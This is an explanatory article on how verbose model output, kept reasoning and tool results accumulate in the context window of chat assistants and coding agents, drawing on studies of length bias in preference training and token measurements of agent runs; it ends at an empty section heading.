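# How verbose model output uses up the context window in conversations and agent runs

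## How does a model's own output end up in its context window?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes what comes next. It works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The assistant seems to remember a conversation because the chat program sends the model the conversation so far with every new message, including the model's own earlier replies. The model's parameters do not change as it answers, and it keeps nothing from the exchange once it finishes a reply.

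The user reads or skims a reply once, but the model receives it as input on every later call. A polite opening or a closing summary takes the user a second or two to read, but it remains in the model's input for the rest of the conversation.

### Calls, tokens and the window

OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer who builds a chat on one has to add each reply and the user's next message to the history, then send all of it again. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so that the developer sends only the new message and an identifier. The model still processes the whole history, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

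OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a tutorial for developers, shows such a history for a technical support assistant. After a customer writes nine words about a red light blinking on a laptop, the stored history holds that message, a reasoning item and a reply of about 150 words, even though the assistant was instructed to be concise. In step 1 of the reply, the assistant asks the customer to note where the light is and how it blinks, and in step 5 it asks the customer to report the same details. When the customer writes again, all of this goes back to the model.

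The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the tokens that count towards this limit include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of available tools, every message, image and document, and the reply the model is still writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Anthropic gives its newer Claude models 1 million tokens and the others 200,000. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists 1 million for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 256,000 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6. For scale, it puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens.

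Anthropic's servers reject a request if the input alone exceeds the context window. If a reply reaches the limit before it is finished, recent Claude models stop writing. Chat applications can avoid both problems by quietly leaving out the oldest messages, which Anthropic says claude.ai may do.

The server doesn't have to reprocess the whole history each time it is sent. In the first phase of a call, called prefill, the model reads the input, many tokens at once, and stores intermediate results for each token. In the second phase, decode, it writes the output one token at a time, using the stored results for all the text before each new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the server can reuse the store and prefill only what is new. Providers offer this reuse as prompt caching and charge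 less for cached tokens (for GPT-6 Astra, a tenth of the normal input price). But as Anthropic points out, cached tokens take up as much of the context window as any others.

### How an agent's history grows

In a chat, the history grows at the pace of the user's typing. An agent removes that brake. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools: it searches files, runs commands, edits code. The program around it, the harness, carries out the tool calls and decides what history the model receives; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes such a harness. Each call to the model within a run is a step, and the text that a tool returns is a tool result. A turn is a user message plus everything that follows it until the next user message, so a single turn may contain dozens of steps. (The literature is not consistent here, and some papers on agents write "turn" where the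 meaning is a step.)

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, recorded Claude Code at work on five sets of test tasks and wrote the growth of the history as a rule. In words:

new history = old history + reasoning + message + tool calls + tool results

In symbols, with small changes to their notation:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ∥ Φ(θᵢ, mᵢ, uᵢ) ∥ oᵢ

Hᵢ is the history before step i. The model's output in that step has up to three parts: the reasoning tokens θ, which it writes before acting; the message m, which the user can see; and the tool calls u. The tool results are o. The symbol ∥ appends one text to another, and Φ is the formatting that marks where each part begins and ends. Any part can be empty. For example, a model that does not reason before acting has no θ, and the last step of a normal run has no u or o. The rule removes nothing from the history, so everything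 the model writes in one step is part of its input in the next.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a test for invoices dated 31 January fails, and to fix the fault without changing the test file. The system prompt, tool descriptions and request total 3,060 tokens (the numbers in this example are invented). In step 1, the agent says it will look for the code that calculates the due date, then searches for it. In step 2, it edits the file and runs the tests, making both tool calls in one output. In step 3, it reports to the user.

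| Step | Input | Reasoning | Message | Tool calls | Tool results | History afterwards |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1. Search the code | 3,060 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 900 | 4,150 |
| 2. Edit and test | 4,150 | 200 | 60 | 150 | 250 | 4,810 |
| 3. Report | 4,810 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 5,060 |

The history ends at 5,060 tokens, but the three calls together took 12,020 tokens of input, because each call processed the history from the beginning. Caching would avoid most of the recomputation. The 40-token announcement in step 1 duplicates the tool call after it, which already records that the agent searched and for what. The model receives that announcement again in steps 2 and 3, and in every step of every later turn. In a 50-step run, it would have received the announcement as input 49 times.

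### What happens to earlier reasoning

Messages, tool calls and tool results normally stay in the history until the harness or the developer removes them. Yuan and colleagues note that reasoning also stays while an agent is still working on one request. Anthropic requires developers who return a tool result to include the accompanying reasoning, unaltered, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends sending back all reasoning since the last user message. Once the user writes again, whether earlier reasoning stays depends on the provider and the model. In the example above, the next turn starts from 5,060 tokens if the 370 tokens of reasoning are kept and from 4,690 if they are removed.

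By default, OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 do not receive the reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models do, unless the developer switches this off, and GPT-6.1 Sol also supports keeping it. OpenAI advises developers to check a field in each response that shows which behaviour applied. Developers never see the reasoning, only encrypted items that they can pass back, and a model from a different family cannot use them. The service may also leave out old reasoning items that a developer sends, so the size of a request is not a reliable guide to how full the context window is. OpenAI bills reasoning as output when the model writes it, whether or not it is visible.

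Anthropic's defaults have also moved toward keeping earlier reasoning. Its servers keep it for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models, and automatically strip it from the history for older models. Developers can override either default. Anthropic charges for reasoning once as output and, if it stays in the history, again as input on later requests.

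Google preserves reasoning through thought signatures. Google's *Thought signatures* describes them as encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, which developers should send back exactly as received. With Gemini 3 models, a request that omits them during tool use fails with an error. According to Google's cloud documentation, developers must return the signatures from previous responses for the model to keep the full context across turns.

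OpenAI and Anthropic used to discard reasoning at the end of a turn, but their newer default is to keep it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says this improves quality over several turns and makes better use of the cache. Cutting text from the middle of a history prevents the server from reusing what it had stored for everything after the cut. Keeping the reasoning can make the history much larger. In an example usage record from OpenAI, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so only 162 would have reached the next turn under the older practice.

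Keeping reasoning also makes a conversation's history harder to edit. According to an Anthropic help page, the service returns an error for some accounts if a developer has changed the messages before a kept reasoning block. The developer can avoid the error by removing the affected blocks, but the model can then no longer use that reasoning.

### Length and filler

Long output is not bad in itself. Length is the total number of tokens, while verbosity is how many of them are filler, meaning text that one could delete without loss to the reader or to the model's later work. A 3,000-token reply to a request for a program may contain no filler, while a 60-token answer to a yes-or-no question may be mostly filler.

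For shorter answers from GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to keep required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers prompts against more specific habits, such as summarising conclusions that begin "In short", the phrase "it's worth noting", announcements of what the model will not do, and unsolicited warnings and disclaimers. OpenAI writes that these prompts address behaviour it observed in GPT-6 Astra, so the habits persist in its most capable models.

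The common kinds of filler are opening remarks, restated instructions, caveats that would fit any answer, narration of the next action, closing recaps, and offers of further help. The invented reply below contains most of them and could be the 200-token report from step 3.

| Text of the reply | Kind | What a later turn could need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good catch, and thanks for flagging this! | Opening remark | Nothing |
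| You asked me to find out why the test for invoices dated 31 January fails and to fix it without changing the test file. | Restated instruction | Nothing, while the user's own message is in the history |
| The fault was in due_date() in billing.py: it added one to the month and kept the day, which produced 31 February. | Finding | The cause and its location |
| It now falls back to the last day of the month, and all 14 tests pass. | Result | The new behaviour and the state of the tests |
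| I did not change reports.py, which has its own copy of the calculation and probably the same fault. | Specific caveat | An open problem and where to find it |
| Please note that dates can be tricky, and you should always review code carefully before using it in production. | Generic caveat | Nothing |
| In summary, I found the cause of the failure, corrected the calculation and confirmed that the tests pass. | Closing recap | Nothing new |
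| Let me know if you would like me to add more tests or look at anything else! | Offer | Nothing, unless the user answers "yes, please" |

The three useful sentences make up 55 of the 140 words. Sorting the sentences takes more judgment than the table suggests. In the sentence about reports.py, the agent says what it left unchanged, and OpenAI's suggested prompts for GPT-6 include an instruction to avoid that sort of statement. A model that followed the instruction literally would leave out the most useful warning in the reply. The generic caveat in the next row has much the same form but no content, and a reader has to know the task to tell the two apart because looking for stock phrases won't separate them.

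Whether text in a reply is redundant also depends on what else stays in the history. The agent learned about reports.py from the search in step 1, so while the 900-token tool result remains, the sentence repeats something the model could look up. But harnesses often clear old tool results to save space, and some models lose their earlier reasoning when the turn ends. After that, the sentence in the reply may be the only record of the second fault. Similarly, the restated instruction is redundant until something removes the user's original message.

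When a model narrates its next action, the narration can help the person watching but be useless to the model afterwards. OpenAI suggests asking the model for a short preamble when users would otherwise face a long silence while it reasons. The preamble serves its purpose within seconds, but by default it stays in the history. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI also recommends that developers who send these preambles back to the model keep the label "commentary" on them, since without it the model may treat a preamble as its final answer.

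## Why do models write more than the task needs?

OpenAI offers developers prompts that discourage recaps and stock warnings because its models include both by default. Other models write far more or far less for the same request, so wordiness isn't a fixed property of language models. Much of it appears to come from training, particularly the stage where a model learns which of two replies people prefer.

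### How much models differ

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that could each be answered very briefly. Of these, 60 were unclear inputs such as "42" or "help", which needed only a short clarifying question, 126 asked for a single fact, and 118 asked for one command or line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was correct and clear, then counted how many more characters each model wrote, excluding reasoning and formatting marks. The table gives the median excess for each type of prompt for seven of the models, and the last column averages the three medians.

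| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average surplus of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, at roughly 240 words per answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from the same company and generation, but Sonnet wrote almost three times as much surplus text. The amount also depends on the kind of request. GPT-5 (not in the table) added 9 characters to a typical factual answer and 273 to a typical reply to an unclear input. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash replied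 with a list that included the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, a baseball player's shirt and a Spider-Man film.

Newer models were slightly wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, which would account for about 4% of the variation. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the length of older models' answers with that of reference answers and also found large differences between families. GPT-3 models mostly wrote one to three times the reference length, GPT-4 models three to ten times, and Llama 3.1 models often more than ten times.

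The prompts in Borisov and colleagues' test are trivial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, began to report output tokens, cost and time per task on its Intelligence Index, a set of much harder tests that leans towards agent work. Models spent from 1.5 minutes (Grok 4.3) to 13.5 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.6) writing per task. Some of that range comes from differences in writing speed, but according to Artificial Analysis, Sonnet 4.6 took longer than the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8 (6.4 minutes) because Sonnet wrote more tokens. Many of the tokens are useful on tasks like these, so the figures measure length but are little help in measuring filler.

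Developers can change how much a model writes from one version to the next. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Artificial Analysis review of two Gemini previews from September 2025. In reasoning mode, the new Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 50% fewer output tokens than its predecessor to complete Artificial Analysis's index, and the new Gemini 2.5 Flash used 24% fewer than its predecessor.

### How preference training rewards length

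A developer first trains a model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Next usually comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a variant of it. RLHF starts with comparisons: people see a prompt and two replies, and choose the better reply. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. If R(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

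P(y₁ preferred) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

Raters should be equally likely to choose either of two replies with equal scores. If one scores a point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

In the last stage, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It maximises

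R(x, y) − λ · D(new model ‖ starting model)

where D measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how much that drift costs.

A slight preference for length among raters can become a strong one by the end of this process. If raters choose the longer reply 55.7% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else from them, it will score the longer of any two replies about 0.23 points higher. This gap is small, but an algorithm that maximises the score will favour the longer reply every time.

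The 55.7% comes from real data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through the whole process with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three sets of comparisons. In the first set, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The second took its preferences from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The third, RLCD, contained dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

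| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between a reply's length and its reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers compared replies of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, these scored hardly any better after training, and almost the whole gain came from writing longer replies. The reward model was the main cause. It learned little from most of its training comparisons, and its confident predictions, including many of the wrong ones, largely followed length.

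Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for being close to a target length. On the three datasets, simulated raters preferred the resulting models to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary PPO. The raters were themselves language models and may have favoured length, but length alone did not determine their choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although these replies averaged 141 tokens and those from the length-trained model averaged only 118. Training for length had evidently changed the content of the replies too.

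Better data helped in one case. When the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training. The simulated raters preferred it to the model trained with ordinary PPO 57% of the time. After the same balancing on WebGPT, the reward model predicted people's choices little better than chance.

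### Do raters and automated judges still favour length?

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them could be for the length or the content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, first into a padded version and then back into a plain one. Three people judged each pair. So did four reward models and three language models acting as judges, which chose the padded version 60.1% of the time.

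The researchers ran similar tests on lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, including length, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models had learned to favour features that people mildly disliked when they saw them in isolation. The result for length is less clear-cut, because the paper's example of a padded answer adds real information, such as how many minutes to exercise each day.

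Language models now often replace human raters in both training and testing, and the newest ones are less likely to favour padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven such judges 500 pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, with one answer in each pair clearer than the other. They then padded one answer in each pair. Padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, but made all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, less likely to choose it. When the clearer answer was padded, this changed more than 5% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond what chance would explain, even though they were instructed to ignore length.

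Lukassen and colleagues also point out a flaw in the benchmark they built on. It pads only the worse answer, so a judge may look accurate just because it dislikes padding.

Other studies from 2026 disagree about the direction of the bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured answers that the researchers had expanded with filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, but it used a single set of instructions and warns against generalising. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school maths questions, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise them. Developers can no longer assume that a judge or reward model favours longer answers, so they need to test the one they use.

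Newer training methods can still inflate length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports on training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. The model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the reward included a correction for length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. According to the paper, gains with the correction matched or exceeded those from standard GRPO, so the extra thousand tokens did not improve the model's score on that benchmark.

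### When the longer answer is better

The preference for longer answers is partly due to their content. *Judging the Judges* also compared complete answers with truncated versions of the same answers. Each of the five judges, including the two that did not favour filler, picked the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

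Reward models' bias towards longer answers is difficult to remove because length is also a clue to whether an answer is complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews attempts to train reward models that ignore length. Two methods weakened the link between length and reward, but the resulting models predicted people's choices less accurately and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people favoured the longer reply.

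What users say they want also differs from how they read. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an interview study of health questions, participants were more likely to report scanning long answers for the relevant part, whereas participants in an earlier round had more often read shorter answers in full. When asked about length, they still tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. The study had only 11 participants, so it can't show how common this is. The finding fits research that Borisov and colleagues cite, in which people wanted simple explanations of simple things and fuller ones only when the subject called for them.

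None of this justifies greetings or closing recaps, which add no content. But a developer might tolerate them because a reward model that gives higher scores to thorough answers may also give higher scores to answers that only look thorough.

### The reward covers one reply

The reward R(x, y) in ordinary RLHF depends on the prompt x and a single reply y. The prompt can contain a whole earlier conversation, so a model can learn to answer well after a long history. But the amount of context the reply would take up in later calls has no effect on its score.

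Even a rater with no bias towards length would penalize filler too little, because the rater never sees the later steps in which the model receives it again. The coding agent's report in the previous section had 140 words, of which 85 were filler. A rater who compares it with a shorter report reads those 85 words once and may not mind them. If the user then sets the agent another task that takes 20 steps, the model receives the same 85 words as input at each step, for a total of 1,700 words.

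Researchers have built rewards that take later turns into account. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and scores the whole conversation, so a reply earns more if it leads to a better outcome several turns later. *CollabSciReM* (2026) applies the idea to scientific conversations, simulates at most four turns ahead, and subtracts a penalty based on the total number of tokens. The paper describes its target, "verbosity sprawl", as a common failure of RLHF.

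*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives enough detail to see how much such a penalty can weigh. Its reward for a conversation is

R = task score − 0.01 × C

C = α · n/N + (1 − α − β) · min(1, ℓᵤ/Bᵤ) + β · min(1, ℓₐ/Bₐ)

The task score runs from 0 to 1. The cost C combines the number of user turns n, the user's tokens ℓᵤ and the assistant's visible tokens ℓₐ, each divided by a maximum or a budget. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. C cannot exceed 1.

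The longest possible conversation therefore loses 0.01, as much as a drop of one percentage point in the task score. Between two conversations with equal task scores, the shorter one still scores higher overall, so training discourages text that achieves nothing. But any habit that raises the task score by more than one percentage point outweighs the penalty, however many words it takes, and once the assistant has used up its token budget, further words add no penalty. The formula also counts each token only once, so a sentence in the first reply carries the same penalty as one in the last, although the model will receive the first as input on every later turn.

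If the reward covers the whole conversation, a long first reply that makes a later answer worse lowers the score, even without a token penalty. But a long reply that only makes later calls slower and more expensive doesn't change the reward unless the designers add a term for speed or cost.

The same applies to training on agent runs. Suppose the reward depends on whether the agent's code passes its tests. No rater is there to reward a friendly opening, so the model has no direct incentive to write filler. But filler that doesn't affect the result isn't penalized either, unless it pushes the run over a token limit or the designers penalize token use. A model that learned wordy habits in chat training could presumably keep many of them. These multi-turn methods come from research papers, none of which describes how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini was trained. The papers show that developers can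 include the burden on later turns in the reward, but not that they usually do.

### Caveats and repeated questions

Hedges and restated questions have causes besides a general preference for length, and one may be how raters judge vague answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, often choosing an answer that made many broad claims over one that made a few specific ones. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. This is a conjecture, since the experiment measured which answers the models chose, not why.

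Safety training is another plausible source of caveats. Raters checking for harmful answers have a reason to mark down a missing warning but little reason to mark down an unnecessary one. How much this contributes is unclear. The first version of Borisov and colleagues' benchmark has no requests that deserve a short, firm refusal, but they plan to add some to see which models pad the refusal with boilerplate.

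Models also write more when they are unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate. They gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three tokens, told them to answer as concisely as possible, and counted any answer over three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose answers 29% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on a test of general knowledge to 50% on questions about whole books and film scripts.

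The researchers sampled the verbose answers that were not fully correct and sorted the sample into five types: repeating the question, answering vaguely, listing several candidates, adding detail and adding formatting. One model gave a vague answer when asked for the size of a dataset, replying that it was very large. Of the sampled answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash gave on the general-knowledge test, 68% repeated the question.

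Verbose answers were also worse, containing on average 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise ones across all the models and datasets. The measure should have favoured verbose answers, because a longer answer has more chances to include the right words. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did 9 points better on the book and film questions when it was verbose.

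Zhang and colleagues found that longer answers tended to go with greater model uncertainty. They estimated uncertainty from the probabilities that open models assigned to their own words and, for a closed model, from several sampled answers to the same question. Both measures showed the same pattern, which they explain by how an answer begins. When a model is confident of an answer, it gives the answer's first token a high probability. When it is unsure, it spreads the probability over many tokens and tends to pick a safe one, such as the first word of the question. A sentence that begins that way can't stop after one word, so the answer gets longer.

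The evidence for this account is a correlation and a close look at a few examples, and the models are from 2024. The three-token limit is also strict. It counts "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" as verbose, although a user might want the time as well as the name (which was wrong in this case). If newer models behave the same way, a restated question is partly a sign that the model is unsure. The restatement stays in the history without the probabilities that would show how unsure the model was when it wrote it.

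## How much of the window does the model's own text fill?

In most public collections of chats, the model wrote between three quarters and nine tenths of the conversation. Its share varies more in agent runs, where tool results often take up more of the history than the model's own text. That text is mostly reasoning and tool calls, with comparatively little of the prose where greetings and recaps appear.

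### Counting the tokens in a run

To find the model's share of a run, a developer can log every request and response and assign each token to one of seven kinds: system prompt, tool definitions, user text, model messages, reasoning, tool calls or tool results. The log usually labels each item by type, so a short program can do most of the sorting. The model's own text consists of its messages, reasoning and tool calls.

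The model's share of the tokens depends on whether the developer counts each token once, when it enters the history, or again every time the model receives it. If a run has K calls and nothing leaves the history, the model receives the starting text in all K calls and the text added in step i in each of the K − i later calls. The table gives both counts for the invented three-step run from the first section, in which an agent fixes a failing invoice test.

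| Kind of text | Added once | Share | Received as input over three calls | Share |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| System prompt, tool definitions and user text | 3,060 | 60% | 9,180 | 76% |
| Reasoning | 370 | 7% | 440 | 4% |
| Messages | 300 | 6% | 140 | 1% |
| Tool calls | 180 | 4% | 210 | 2% |
| Tool results | 1,150 | 23% | 2,050 | 17% |
| Total | 5,060 | 100% | 12,020 | 100% |

The agent wrote 850 of the 5,060 tokens in the history at the end of the run, or 17%. Its text makes up only 7% of the input, partly because its longest message came last and no later call included it. The agent wrote 42.5% of the 2,000 tokens added after the user's request. This percentage is the best guide to a longer run, since the starting text stays the same size while the rest of the history grows.

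A published token total may count all the text a model processed during a run, which can be far more than its context window ever held. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 60,000 runs of coding agents consumed 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. But none of the three models could hold more than 256,000 tokens at once, and two were limited to 65,536. The harnesses never shortened the history, so the total must include tokens that the models received more than once.

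How some text is classified also depends on how the developer built the harness. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave some coding agents a scratchpad tool, which accepts free-form thoughts and returns only a confirmation. Thoughts written to the scratchpad count as a tool call, though an agent without the tool could write the same words as reasoning.

Tool results can include text that a model wrote. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, which works in its own window and sends back a report. The main agent's history records this report as a tool result. When Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code with a Qwen model on software tasks, these reports averaged about 1,700 tokens. A file that an agent created earlier also counts as a tool result when the agent reads it back. To measure how much text any model wrote, a developer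 has to trace such results to their source.

### Who writes most of a chat?

In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had published by link from five chat services between April 2023 and October 2025. They compared these with older collections, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where visitors tried 25 models, and WildChat, from a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep the logs. The table shows average lengths in tokens. Its last column is the model's average divided by the sum of the user's and the model's averages.

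| Collection | Turns per conversation | User's message | Model's reply | Model's share |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.02 | 70 | 216 | 76% |
| WildChat | 1.61 | 1,993 | 520 | 21% |
| ShareChat, all services | 4.62 | 135 | 1,115 | 89% |
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 142 | 1,230 | 90% |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 33 | 573 | 95% |
| Grok | 3.69 | 179 | 1,142 | 86% |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 185 | 803 | 81% |
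| Claude | 4.49 | 139 | 576 | 81% |

On all five services in ShareChat, the model wrote at least four fifths of the text. The model's share is highest on Perplexity, which answers questions from web searches, because its users write so little.

WildChat is the exception because its user messages vary so widely in length. The standard deviation is about 8,800 tokens, more than four times the mean, so a minority of very long messages probably makes up most of the user text. Many WildChat conversations also repeat one another. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for repeated wording cut one set of English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. If some of the repeated messages are long templates, a few heavy users could shift the average substantially. *Search Arena* (2025) puts the average WildChat prompt at 595,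 less than a third of the ShareChat paper's figure, though the two may use different units. The other collections are a safer guide to a typical chat than WildChat's mean.

The older logs also come from older models. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) notes that 76% of users in the one-million-conversation edition of WildChat used a version of GPT-3.5. In the later, larger edition, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90% of conversations. On average, replies in ShareChat are more than twice as long as those in WildChat. This may be because newer models write more, but people may also be more likely to publish a conversation when the answers are long and impressive.

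*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations with more recent models. Its 1,058 participants did everyday tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The median conversation had eight messages, or four turns as this reference counts them (the paper calls each message a turn). Participants had ten minutes for each task, so the study can't show how long people talk to a model without a time limit.

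An application can't simply drop old replies, because users often build on them. In the ThoughtTrace conversations, users extended or built on the previous task in 57% of their messages and switched to a completely new request in only 12.5%. If a user asks for a cheaper version of an itinerary, the model needs the original itinerary, and the greeting and closing offer around it usually stay in the history too.

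Most chats fill only a small part of the window. The average ShareChat conversation has 4.62 turns at 1,250 tokens per turn, for a total of about 5,800 tokens, or 3% of a 200,000-token window. Half the conversations had no more than two turns. The true history is larger because the published conversations leave out the service's system prompt and tool definitions, and include reasoning only for Grok and Claude. Reasoning can make up most of a model's output, so where a service keeps it from earlier turns, the model's share could be well above 89%.

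### What agents write

Yuan and colleagues break down in detail what agents write. They ran Claude Code with two open-weight models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, each with reasoning switched on ("Thinking") and off ("Instant"). The tasks came from five benchmarks: ADE-Bench (data analytics), DABStep (multi-step data analysis), GAIA (general questions, many of which need web tools), SWE-bench Pro (changes to software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line). For DABStep and SWE-bench Pro, they drew 100 tasks at random because the full sets would have cost too much to run. A program between the harness and the model logged every request.

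The next table divides the output into reasoning, tool calls and messages. Ranges cover the five benchmarks unless otherwise noted. The message figures are the remainder after subtracting reasoning and tool calls.

| Model | Reasoning | Tool calls | Messages |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemma Thinking | 45.8–67.6% | 48.2% on SWE-bench Pro | at most 6% on SWE-bench Pro |
| Gemma Instant | none | 87.8–98.2% | 1.8–12.2% |
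| Qwen Thinking | 29.0–40.7% | 50.8–63.7% on four benchmarks | at most 20% on those four |
| Qwen Instant | none | 70.4–81.6% | 18.4–29.6% |

Messages are the smallest part wherever the data allow a comparison, and they would contain most of the opening remarks, narration and recaps described in the first section. Without reasoning, messages made up at least 18% of Qwen's output on every benchmark and at most about 12% of Gemma's, although both models used the same harness and sets of tasks.

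These are shares of the model's output, but the window also holds everything the tools returned. Yuan and colleagues compared the model's output at each step with the new input the harness appended. The average ratio of appended to output tokens ranged from 1.5 to 7.3, depending on the model and benchmark. If all the appended text came from outside the model, the model wrote roughly 12% to 40% of what a step added. This conversion is rough because a few steps with huge tool results or very short outputs can raise the average ratio. The median ratio was often below 1.5, so in those cases the model wrote more than 40% of the new text in at least half of the steps.

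Total input averaged between 54 and 560 times the output, but this ratio understates how much of the window the model's own text fills. Most of that input is history the model had already received, including what it wrote in earlier steps.

#### Steps and context sizes

Most combinations of model and benchmark averaged between 12 and 62 steps per task. Gemma Instant had the longest runs, reaching up to 786 steps on ADE-Bench, 640 on DABStep, 617 on GAIA and 470 on Terminal-Bench.

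Runs with many steps did not always have large histories. SWE-bench Pro produced the largest histories, averaging 68,700 to 80,100 tokens depending on the model, with maximums between 146,000 and 166,000. On ADE-Bench, Gemma Instant averaged 108.8 steps and 60,300 tokens, while Gemma Thinking averaged 18.0 steps and 37,200 tokens. Gemma Thinking, the model with reasoning, therefore added far more text per step, but its longest history was 86,000 tokens, about half of Gemma Instant's maximum of 171,000.

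Failed runs usually ended with longer histories than successful ones. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen Thinking averaged 79,200 tokens when it failed and 44,400 when it succeeded. In a smaller test of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, failed runs used 27.5% more tokens than successful ones on Terminal-Bench and 20.2% more on SWE-bench Pro. One exception was Gemma Instant on SWE-bench Pro, where successful runs had longer histories than failed ones (82,200 tokens against 72,300). A long history can be a sign that the agent is stuck, but some tasks need one.

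#### An agent that mostly reasons

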